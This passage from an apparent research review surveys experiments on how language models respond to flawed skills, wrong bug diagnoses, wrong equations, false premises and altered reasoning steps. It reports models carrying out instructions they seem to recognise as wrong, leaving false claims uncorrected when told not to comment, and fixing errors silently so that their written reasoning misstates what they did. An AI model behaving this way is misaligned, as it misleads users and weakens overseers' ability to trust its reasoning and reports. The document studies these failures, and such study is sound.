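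The counts show how skills fail but not how often, because the researchers searched for pairs in which one run failed and the other passed. Only 38 of the 125 failures came from comparing a run with a skill to a run without one. In the other 87, the agent failed with one skill and passed with another, so the first skill may only have been less helpful. Of the 38 clearer cases of harm, 17 involved doing the task wrongly, leaving something out or running out of time, so most of the other 21 must have involved the wrong location or software environment.

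The number of irrelevant skills is low partly because Dong and colleagues added only skills whose descriptions closely matched the original ones, and let the agent choose not to load them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports results for agents that could find only general skills that did not fit their tasks. Compared with having no skills, Kimi's success rate fell from 21.8% to 19.8% and Qwen's from 20.5% to 19.7%, while Claude's rose by 3 points. These differences are small, but they suggest that weaker models are worse at ignoring an unsuitable skill.

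### Better execution of the wrong method

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, studied skills that a model had written from records of five earlier attempts at the same task. They tested two agents on three sets of tasks. In all six combinations, skills based on five successes raised the success rate and skills based on five failures lowered it. With GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the rate was 59.4% without a skill, 75.5% with skills from successes and 51.6% with skills from failures.

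Mixed records could still produce good skills if the model writing the skills was told which attempts had failed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same tasks, skills based on three successes and two failures, all labeled, raised the success rate from 50.0% to 74.6%. Without the labels, the rate fell to 40.0%. The failed attempts were apparently useful as warnings but harmful when the model treated them as good advice.

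To see which problems the skills solved, Jiang and colleagues had a language model classify 528 runs with skills and 528 matching runs without them. With skills, failures from the software environment fell from 5.3% to 0.2% of runs, and output format mistakes fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Algorithm errors changed little, from 8.3% to 7.4%, as did failures that occurred because the agent had not properly tested its work, from 12.5% to 11.7%.

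Skills seem to help an agent carry out its chosen method but do little to correct a wrong one. They also bring new problems, since the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's advice in 10.0% of runs. These percentages are rough, because the classifier labeled 10.4% of the runs without a skill as successes guided by one, which suggests that it made a fair number of mistakes. Overall success was 61.9% with skills and 59.1% without. The difference could be chance, although the average with skills includes those based on failures.

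Even a sound method can do harm if the agent can't carry it out in time. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same skills with nine combinations of model and agent software. The skills raised average success in all nine, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, but on 32 of the 87 tasks they helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, because each condition had only three runs.

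One of the clearer cases was an exam-scheduling task. The skills recommended integer programming, an exact mathematical method, although the task also allowed approximate ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed all three runs without the skills, at least once with an approximate search. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three, and in one it first set up the equations incorrectly and then kept debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills and software. In one of them, its integer program also stopped before finishing, and it switched to an approximate method.

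## Recognising a wrong instruction and following it anyway

A model that follows a bad workflow or skill may have missed the mistake, or it may have noticed the mistake and gone ahead anyway. A model that can't see a mistake needs more ability or more information, while one that sees it and complies may only need different instructions or training. In Box²-Bench, one model pointed out an inconsistency in a workflow and then followed the bad steps. Experiments with wrong advice about code, wrong equations and false statements give some idea of how often models do this.

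### Wrong diagnoses of software bugs

In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) asked five models to fix 538 short Python programs, each with a bug and a set of tests. In one setting, the prompt included a correct diagnosis of the bug. In another, it included a wrong diagnosis that blamed a real but unrelated part of the code in the confident tone of a senior developer. In the third, the model had to find the bug itself.

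One program traces a path around a grid. It crashes when the walker has to turn back, because it calls "to_back" but the function is defined as "to_backt". Qwen3-Coder received a wrong diagnosis that placed the bug in the code that handles right turns, with an instruction to replace part of that code. The model made the change, and its program passed 5 of the 99 tests, compared with 30 when it received the correct diagnosis and 30 when it had to find the bug itself.

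A program counted as fixed only if it passed every test.

| Model | Fixed with correct diagnosis | Fixed with wrong diagnosis | Programs fixed only with the correct one | Programs fixed only with the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% | 68 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% | 175 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% | 147 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% | 187 | 23 |
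| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% | 118 | 34 |

Jaiswal and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which compares the last two columns. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

It comes to between 45 and 140 for these models, and chance alone would rarely produce a value above 4. (The values printed in the paper are slightly lower, but they support the same conclusion.)

However, the test compares correct diagnoses with wrong ones, so part of the gap may be the lost benefit of a correct diagnosis. The paper is inconsistent about how wrong diagnoses compared with the no-guidance baseline, in which the model finds the bug itself. In the text, Jaiswal and colleagues write that wrong diagnoses were worse than self-diagnosis, without naming any exception. The caption of the chart with these scores limits the claim to the three open models (Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5).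 If the caption is right, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no worse with a wrong diagnosis than with no guidance.

The models followed the wrong diagnosis less often than the paper's title suggests. Even with a wrong diagnosis, each model still fixed between 60% (GLM-5) and 87% (GPT-5.3 Codex) of the programs it fixed with the correct one. In those cases, the model presumably found the real bug itself, unless the wrong diagnosis was closer to the truth than the researchers intended.

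### Did the models know?

In a separate test, each model received the same buggy programs and wrong diagnoses and had to answer whether each diagnosis identified the real cause. The models mostly answered no. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that models recognise an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway, which they call "blind obedience".

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the classification test contained no correct diagnoses. A model that rejected every diagnosis would have had a perfect score. Even a model that can tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones may not check them unless asked. McNemar's test doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it uses only the results of the two repair settings. A more direct test would count how often a model made the changes recommended by diagnoses it called wrong.

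It is also unclear whether the models were free to disagree. The researchers required each wrong diagnosis to state what to change and where, so it also served as an instruction. The paper does not include the rest of the prompt. The researchers scored only the code, so a model that made the change but warned that it wouldn't help would have counted as blindly obedient.

A model can also fail the tests without having obeyed the wrong instruction. In one case, Qwen3-Coder received a wrong diagnosis with an instruction to rework the indexing in a function that recognises a shape. It seems to have replaced the function's logic with a table of shapes, and all 24 tests crashed. Jaiswal and colleagues label this blind obedience, but it looks more like a failed rewrite.

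### Repeated advice and longer reasoning

In three follow-up experiments, the models had up to five more attempts. Some had failed to find the bug themselves. When these models could see a failing test after each attempt, most that recovered did so within two.

In the second follow-up, the tested models kept receiving wrong advice. Before each of the five attempts, GPT-5.1 Codex wrote a new diagnosis based on the problem and the current code, without seeing any test results. The tested model received this diagnosis along with a failing test. The rate at which models recovered and produced a working program stayed flat over the five attempts, which Jaiswal and colleagues interpret as sustained obedience.

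This experiment included only programs that a model had already made worse, meaning that more tests failed after its first attempt than before, so it can't show how often models in general follow repeated wrong advice. A model counted as obedient if any test still failed at the end, or if it reached its output limit without producing code.

One of the paper's examples shows the problem. The program decides which player wins a game played on a string of letters. The first new diagnosis told Qwen3-Coder to delete a special case it had added earlier. This was good advice, and the number of tests passed rose from 25 to 90 out of 103. The next two diagnoses told the model to change the range of a loop, but it left the loop unchanged both times. The run was nevertheless counted as obedient because 13 tests still failed.

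In the last follow-up, the models tried to fix the damaged programs without further advice, and most of these programs never passed all their tests. Jaiswal and colleagues call the damage irrecoverable and contrast it with the better recovery in the first follow-up. But the last follow-up included only problems that a model had already failed repeatedly, so they were probably harder. A fairer comparison would have the models start from the original buggy versions of the same programs.

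They also compared zero, low and medium levels of reasoning on 100 problems. More reasoning did not produce more correct programs, and for most models it produced fewer. But each response was limited to 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and models increasingly used these up on reasoning before they wrote any code. Only GPT-5.3 Codex kept producing code reliably. The limit may therefore explain the result more than the reasoning does.

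This comparison also seems to have used only the setting where models find the bug themselves, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model reject a wrong diagnosis. The main results suggest that it might, because GPT-5.3 Codex was the only model that used any reasoning in the main experiment, and its performance fell the least when it was given wrong diagnoses. But it may just be better at programming.

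### Wrong equations from a user

A diagnosis that tells the model what to change is clearly an instruction, but a user who includes an equation in a question may only be offering it as help. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 400 mathematics questions accompanied by wrong equations. GPT-4 wrote correct equations for each question, and GPT-4o-mini then introduced common human errors, such as using the wrong number or operation.

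For each model, the researchers counted only questions it had answered correctly in an earlier run without the equations. When they ran the model again without the equations, its accuracy was still below 100% because its answers varied from run to run. The researchers also tested prompts that told the model either to correct wrong information or to follow everything it was given.

| Model | No equations | Wrong equations | Told to correct errors | Told to follow everything |
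|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.3% | 38.4% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.4% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 69.6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 32.6% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.2% | 55.8% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 82.5% |

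The wrong equations lowered accuracy by 12 to 51 points, even though the models had already shown they could solve the problems. These are older models, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

Feng and colleagues conclude that models treat wrong information as an instruction by default, because accuracy was similar whether or not the prompt told them to follow it. But the models' reasoning shows that they followed the wrong equations in 41.75% of responses by default and 37.75% when told to follow everything. The instruction evidently didn't make them more compliant, so accuracy may have been similar only because the instruction had little effect.

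Five of the eight models did better when told to correct errors, but three did worse. Llama 3.2 1B attempted a correction in 51.5% of its responses, up from 2.25%, but nearly all of those attempts were wrong. The instruction alone was not enough for this model because it usually couldn't produce the right equation.

By default, GPT-4o-mini attempted a correction in only 9.25% of responses, yet it answered 85.6% of the questions correctly. In most of its correct answers, it must therefore have worked around the wrong equation without mentioning it, or the error must not have affected the result. When told to correct errors, it attempted a correction in 94.25% of responses, but its accuracy rose by less than three points. A student with a wrong equation would probably still value being told about the error, even if the final answer stayed the same.

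Two remedies worked better than the instruction. The first was to insert an accurate correction as the opening step of the model's reasoning, which raised accuracy to about 71% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 77% for the 11-billion-parameter one. Corrections inserted later in the reasoning helped less. Inserting the right equation also gives the model information it might not have found, so this remedy doesn't test whether the model can detect errors.

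The second remedy was to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples that began with a correction. Its accuracy with wrong equations rose from 85.6% to 95.1%, or to 95.7% when the prompt also included an instruction to correct errors, but its accuracy on questions without equations fell from 98.0% to 95.3%. The fine-tuned model attempted a correction every time it received a wrong equation. The main tests did not include correct equations from a user, so it is unclear whether the model had learned to tell wrong equations from correct ones or simply to object to any equation. Training a model only on bad workflows leaves the same uncertainty.

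### False statements inside a task

Models often correct a false statement when a question is mainly about it, but leave it uncorrected when it comes with instructions about the output. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this correction suppression. They tested eight models on 300 requests that each contained a false claim, first alone and then with details such as the user's purpose, a required format or a request for no extra comment.

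For example, a user asked for the main features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car had reached customers in 2012. When the user added that this was for a literature review, and asked for formal prose in LaTeX that followed the outline exactly, the model described the car's "public debut" in 2008.

In the headline figures, a claim counts as suppressed if the model corrected it when it appeared alone but fully accepted it in at least one of up to ten task requests. By this measure, suppression ranged from 19% to 90% across the eight models. The rate for a single task request is lower, as the results for these five models show.

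| Model | Corrected the claim alone | Accepted it in at least one task request | Accepted it in a single task request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

The middle column of results covers only claims that the model corrected when they stood alone, while the other columns cover all 300. The number of tries makes a large difference. With an independent 4% chance of accepting a claim on each try, Claude would accept about 34% of claims at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.96¹⁰), close to the 31% observed. Even so, a rate of 30% to 60% for a single request is high for models that corrected most of the same claims when asked plainly.

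Much of the effect came from requests not to comment. GPT-5.1 fully accepted 10% of the claims when only a word limit was added, 18% when it was also discouraged from giving extra explanation, 61% when it was told there was no need to verify the basics, and 90% when it was asked for a statement of fact without caveats. The last two instructions are hardly neutral descriptions of the task. Telling the model to ignore safety guidelines as well reduced the figure to 38%, perhaps because that wording resembles an attack.

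A length limit can matter even when it leaves plenty of room for a correction. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 29% of claims with a 50-word limit and 40% with a 3,000-word limit, but only 15% with no limit, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation for this model.

Chen and colleagues argue that the model still registers the error internally. They measured how unexpected the words of each false claim were to Qwen3.5-9B with and without the task, and the two sets of values were highly correlated (r = 0.96). This shows that the model processed the words similarly in both cases, but not that it identified the claims as false, because true statements can also be unexpected.

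Their steering experiment is more convincing. It used Tan and colleagues' technique for increasing compliance, but pushed the model towards correcting claims instead. On 134 claims whose correction the task had suppressed, steering raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. Telling the model to check facts raised it to 20.5%. In a smaller comparison, the correction rate was 50% with the chosen steering change and 10% with a random change of the same kind. The model could therefore produce many of the missing corrections without new information. But steering lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%, so it isn't yet a practical remedy.

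### What should a model do with a mistaken instruction?

Following a wrong instruction isn't always a failure. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user working in base 8, where 7 + 1 = 10 is correct. A teacher may want a model to reproduce a pupil's misconception, and a developer may want a change for reasons unrelated to the bug. A model that overrides such requests uses its own guess to make a decision that belongs to the user.

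Someone who asks for help with a calculation usually wants the right answer more than faithful use of a bad equation, and a developer who has misdiagnosed a bug wants a working program. In many of these cases, the model can follow the instruction and still help the user get the right result by pointing out the likely mistake. Experiments that score only the code or ask for no extra comment leave little room for this.

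Developers' published guidelines partly address this question with rules about whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for reconciling instructions. The company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline. They also record that OpenAI revised the Spec in September 2025 to clarify how models should handle mistaken instructions, and in August 2026 to clarify how they should handle false or unsupported premises.

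The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already favoured pointing out problems. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists its headings, which include "Highlight possible misalignments" and one about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions. Both were at the guideline level, the lowest in the order, which suggests that flagging a problem was a default that users could switch off. A request for no disclaimers might switch it off, but it is less clear that a word limit should.

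In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally prefers "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", and wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself. Faced with a wrong diagnosis, Claude should presumably consider what the user is trying to achieve and how much harm the mistake could do.

The potential for harm matters most when a model can act. Under the September 2025 revision of OpenAI's Spec, agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. By that principle, an agent has much more reason to stop and ask before following a doubtful instruction to delete a database than one to edit a file the user can restore.

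## An altered step in partial reasoning

A model that follows a user's wrong diagnosis or equation may only be doing what the user seems to want. Altering the model's own reasoning tests its response to a flawed step more cleanly, because nobody has asked it to keep to the mistake. In the usual experiment, researchers take a chain of thought that led to the right answer, change one step, cut off the rest and have the model continue. They then compare the new answer with the original.

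In an example from Jia and Mu, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. In the altered step, she buys 7 more and has 12. The continuation counts as copying if the model gives her 12 apples, as repair if it points out that the number in the problem is 3, and as silent bypass if it carries on with 8 apples.

### How often the answer changes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes an early version of this test from July 2023, which used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%. The chat model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The right answer was 7.2%.

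Averaged over the places where the mistake could appear, the answer changed about 52% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 31% on logic questions. It changed 21% of the time on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 7% on easy school science questions. The model could answer 96% of the science questions correctly without any reasoning, but only 28% of the algebra problems. The researchers suggest that it relied on the written steps when it couldn't answer correctly without them.

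Part of that difference may be noise. The researchers included chains of thought that had led to wrong answers, and the model sampled its words partly at random. On AQuA, where it was right only 43% of the time, a fresh continuation could easily reach a different answer even without a mistake in the text.

To save computation, the researchers compared models of different sizes only by how often the answer changed when the model gave no reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They also tested sums of 2 to 16 numbers, which let them set the difficulty directly. Reasoning made less difference for larger models and on easier sums.

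### Recoveries with and without a visible correction

In May 2024, Yee and colleagues studied how models recovered from errors when they still answered correctly. They had three trained students read the continuations that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B wrote on four sets of school word problems. In one experiment, they raised a number in the reasoning by 1 or 101. The table shows the results on GSM8K.

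| Model | Number raised by | Right answer, correction visible | Right answer, no visible correction | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 50.7% | 28.4% | 21.0% |
| | 101 | 81.1% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 2.7% | 65.0% | 32.3% |
| | 101 | 1.8% | 87.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 2.6% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| | 101 | 7.0% | 72.3% | 20.7% |

The "correction visible" column includes more than repair. Yee and colleagues describe these recoveries as identifying the error, but under their annotation rules, continuations that redo the calculation without comment or write the right number straight after the wrong one also qualify. Some of GPT-4's 50.7% would therefore count as silent bypass under the definitions used here.

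All three models recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4 made more visible corrections, while Claude almost always recovered without one. When Yee and colleagues created typos in the text before the error by replacing ten characters, Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 98.6%, but visible corrections remained below 4%. When they told Claude to notice and fix mistakes, visible corrections rose from 3.2% to 15.9%, and recoveries without a visible correction fell slightly.

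Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. The results fit that view, but they could also come from a single way of detecting errors and a separate tendency to mention them. The paper goes too far in claiming that whatever increased one kind of recovery decreased the other, since the larger error increased both for Llama.

### More copying on harder questions

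Jia and Mu applied the method on a much larger scale in September 2026. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, 11,390 questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They kept the 7,691 that it answered correctly in at least three steps, then altered a step in its reasoning, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. This produced 21,238 continuations.

On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an arithmetic operator. On MMLU and BBH, they used five alterations in words:

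- asserting a wrong answer with confidence, such as "The answer is clearly B"
- ruling out the correct answer
- reversing a conclusion, so that A is to the right of C instead of the left
- adding a misleading analogy
- denying a fact.

Jia and Mu counted continuations with wrong final answers as copying. They used keyword rules and a language model judge, Claude Haiku, to sort the remaining continuations into repair and bypass. They then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

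| Model | Questions | Accuracy before alteration | Copying | Repair | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| | MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| | BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.7% |
| | MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% | 29.8% | 7.5% |
| | BBH | 40.1% | 65.5% | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek distill 7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 83.9% |
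| | MMLU | 52.4% | 2.7% | 46.0% | 51.3% |
| | BBH | 20.2% | 16.8% | 42.3% | 41.0% |

For Gemma and Llama, copying rises as accuracy falls. Jia and Mu's explanation is that the written steps are "decorative" on easy questions, where the model has other ways to reach the answer, but become "load-bearing" on hard ones, where the model follows them even when they are wrong. Difficulty here is relative to the model. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets of questions and copied more on each.

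### Difficulty or the kind of alteration?

GSM8K was the easiest question set for Gemma, but it was also the only one with altered numbers and operators, so comparing the sets can't separate the two explanations. Jia and Mu therefore tested Gemma on the missing combinations. They made 5,400 alterations in words on GSM8K, each asserting a wrong number, and changed numbers in harder tasks. The clearest comparison is with multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks. The table shows the rate of copying.

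| Alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

With either kind of alteration, copying was more common on the harder task. The rates for the two kinds of alteration were similar on GSM8K but differed by almost 46 points on multistep arithmetic.

Jia and Mu then combined all 28,584 continuations in a logistic regression:

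log-odds of copying = a + b × kind + c × difficulty + d × kind × difficulty.

Kind is 1 for a change to a number or operator and 0 for a change in words. Difficulty has four levels: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BBH, and multistep arithmetic. In a version that grouped continuations by question, c was 1.04, so each additional level of difficulty multiplied the odds of copying after a change in words by about 2.8 (e^1.04).

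Jia and Mu used deviance, which is lower when predictions are closer to the outcomes, to measure how much each term improved the fit. Kind reduced deviance by 29.4, difficulty by a further 3,567.0, and the interaction between them by 13.8. Difficulty therefore accounts for 98.8% of the total reduction of 3,610.2, and kind for 0.8%. When they entered difficulty before kind, the shares were 96.7% and 2.9%.

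These are shares of the variation that the regression explains, which is only roughly 11% of the total, as calculated from the published rates. They also don't show how the effect of the kind of alteration differs between tasks. Changing numbers made copying slightly less common on GSM8K and much more common on multistep arithmetic, so the average effect is small.

Some of the effect attributed to difficulty may also have come from the kind of change. According to Jia and Mu, the hardest level on their difficulty scale contained only number changes, so they seem to have counted word changes on the same task, which led to much less copying, as ordinary BBH questions. But difficulty still accounted for 97.1% of the improvement when they treated all of BBH as one level.

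They regard the results within MMLU as their cleanest evidence because all 29 subjects they compared had the same format and alterations. Copying ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma was 93% accurate, to 53.7% on a set of miscellaneous facts. In college mathematics, where Gemma was 36% accurate, the copying rate was 52.2%.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this trend. With four options, guessing at random would give the right answer a quarter of the time. At 36% accuracy, many of the correct chains of thought that Jia and Mu kept may have reached the answer by luck, and any alteration could then change that answer. Testing harmless alterations, such as rewording a step, would show how often this happens.

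### What the labels measure

Jia and Mu tested how much the division between bypass and repair depends on the judge's instructions. They had the judge reclassify Gemma's 15,336 correct continuations under four versions of the instructions, and the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

In one borderline case, the altered step claimed that "not True" is True, but the continuation used the correct value, False, without comment. Under the original instructions, this counted as an implicit correction and therefore as repair, but human annotators labeled it bypass. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes another difficult case, in which a model first writes that it will correct any mistakes but never names the error.

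Jia and Mu had two people label 500 continuations independently. The two labelers agreed 97.4% of the time, but their joint labels matched the published ones only 76.0% of the time. Of 119 continuations with the published label "repair", they labeled 86 as bypass. The sample was chosen to include many disputed cases, so these rates don't apply to the whole set, but the repair figures in the table are probably too high.

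The distinction between copying and everything else is much more reliable. The two annotators always agreed on it, and changing the judge's instructions did not affect it. It was stable because copying was defined by a wrong final answer, and the judge only reclassified continuations with right answers. The copying label is therefore reliable evidence that the model failed to recover, but not that it followed the altered step.

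To check for copying more directly, Jia and Mu measured what share of the words found only in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. The share was higher when the answer was wrong, but on MMLU it was only 3.8%, compared with 1.9% for bypass, which is weak evidence that the model followed the altered step. Llama failed in another way when an altered GSM8K step included a wrong answer. In 97.7% of these cases it wrote nothing more, apparently because it treated that answer as the end of the solution.

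Scoring errors also inflated the measured copying rate on BBH. The annotators examined 35 BBH continuations that a simple rule had labelled as copying and found that 14 had reached the right answer. In most of these, the program that extracted answers had picked up a stray letter "A". If the same proportion of all BBH continuations labelled as copying were mislabelled, Gemma's copying rate on BBH would be about 25% instead of 40.9%, only slightly above its 22.3% on MMLU. The multistep arithmetic results should not have this problem, because a program can compare their numerical answers directly.

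### Copying on easy problems

Other experiments found much more copying on easy problems than the 3.9% for Gemma on GSM8K. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then inserted a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong operator, and each model continued from its own altered opening.

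On GSM8K, the accuracy of Gemma 2 27B fell from 90.8% to 12.1%, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 96.4% to 43.1%. The models kept more of their accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. Gemma's fell from 57.8% to 25.4%, so it kept 44% of its original accuracy, compared with 13% on GSM8K. Jia and Mu found the opposite pattern.

One possible reason is that some of Jia and Mu's alterations on GSM8K could not have changed the answer. If an alteration changes a number in a sum but leaves the correct total in place, the model has no wrong result to carry forward. In multistep arithmetic, almost every number affects the answer. Part of the rise from 3.9% to 64.5% may therefore come from how often the altered number affected the answer. Yee and colleagues, who checked this by hand, found that Llama 3 70B gave wrong answers to 68.3% of GSM8K problems after an error of 1.

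A test with a predictable wrong answer avoids much of this uncertainty. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models lists of facts about made-up words and asked them to follow a chain of two to six links, writing down the word at each step. The researchers then replaced one of these words with another from the list. Because the facts also led from the replacement to a definite final answer, the researchers knew which answer a model would reach if it continued from the error.

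Qwen3 4B gave the predicted wrong answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. The published figures imply a rate of about 95% or more for the two-link chains, which should be the easiest. The model could have looked up the right word again in the prompt, but it could not have recalled it from training.

Copying may therefore depend less on how hard the question is than on whether the model has another way to reach the answer. The two are often linked, since good knowledge of a subject tends to make its questions easier for a model and give it several ways to answer them. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on clinical questions, and its results fit this explanation. All six models' answers depended more on the written reasoning when the questions were harder, although the hardest group had only 23 questions.

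Editing the text can also exaggerate how much a model relied on the original step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text editing with activation patching, which keeps the words the same but changes the model's internal activity as it processes them. They took the activity from a run in which the model had written the replacement word and inserted it where the model had written the original word. In their main test, this produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the activity at a random position.

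On matched cases, patching was 11.4 points less effective than editing the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate the role of the written steps. A model can reread an edited word later, even if it would not have relied on the original. But the patching technique may account for some of the gap, since the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt.

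### Reasoning models

Jia and Mu tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, and larger reasoning models seem to recover much more often. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, the accuracy of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that they usually recovered too.

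The small DeepSeek model in Jia and Mu's study also copied less than Gemma or Llama overall, but its results are harder to interpret. Jia and Mu altered the steps the model wrote after its thinking section, so if the original thinking remained in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from there. The sample was also small, at 1,603 continuations, and copying did not rise steadily as accuracy fell.

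Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into the thinking of Qwen3 4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one case, the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 led a 32-billion-parameter distilled model to conclude in its thinking that the answer was $20, but its final answer was the correct $18.

On GSM8K, the distilled models' thinking ended with a wrong conclusion but their final answer was right in 55–78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Qwen3 4B corrected it within its thinking much more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. But it also gave a right answer without correcting its thinking in 20.1% of cases on GSM8K and 10.8% on MATH-500, so this behavior is not limited to the distilled models.

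The models may sometimes have ignored their thinking and solved the problem again in the final answer, but this can't explain every case, because the pattern persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the question. They propose that the models detect the mistake internally without mentioning it in writing.

The models recovered far less often from mistakes they had made themselves. With no error inserted, the 8-billion-parameter distilled model reached a wrong conclusion in its thinking on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and its final answer was right in only about a ninth of those cases. A model's own mistakes are concentrated in problems it finds hard, whereas inserted mistakes are mostly in problems it can solve, so experiments with altered steps probably overstate how often models recover from their own errors.

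## What decides whether a model recovers

When Silver and colleagues altered the openings of solutions, DeepSeek-R1 recovered far more often than Gemma 2 27B, but the two models differ in both size and training. Other experiments have varied the kind of flaw, its position and who appears to have written it, so these factors can be examined more or less separately.

### The kind of flaw and the size of the model

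In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the opening of a GSM8K solution to finish. They made five kinds of change to the openings, using 100 problems for each:

- an arithmetic error, such as 9 × 4 = 15
- a changed unit, such as 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes
- skipped steps, where the opening breaks off and continues "Therefore, the answer is:"
- redundant steps, which add irrelevant remarks to correct working
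- a false claim that the problem's author thinks a correct equation has some other result.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ten of the models gained or lost compared with an intact opening.

| Model | Arithmetic error | Changed unit | Skipped steps | Redundant steps | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −15 | −6 | −7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | 0 | +2 | −7 |
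| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −3 | 0 | −17 |
| Ministral 8B | −29 | −6 | −10 | +3 | −2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −6 | −6 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −7 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 | 0 | +1 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Arithmetic errors did the most harm on average, but only the two smallest models lost more than 50 points. Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that when a model is ten times larger, the share of its accuracy that it keeps is about 19 percentage points higher after an arithmetic error, but only 6.5 points higher after a changed unit. They had to guess the sizes of the commercial models, so these figures are rough.

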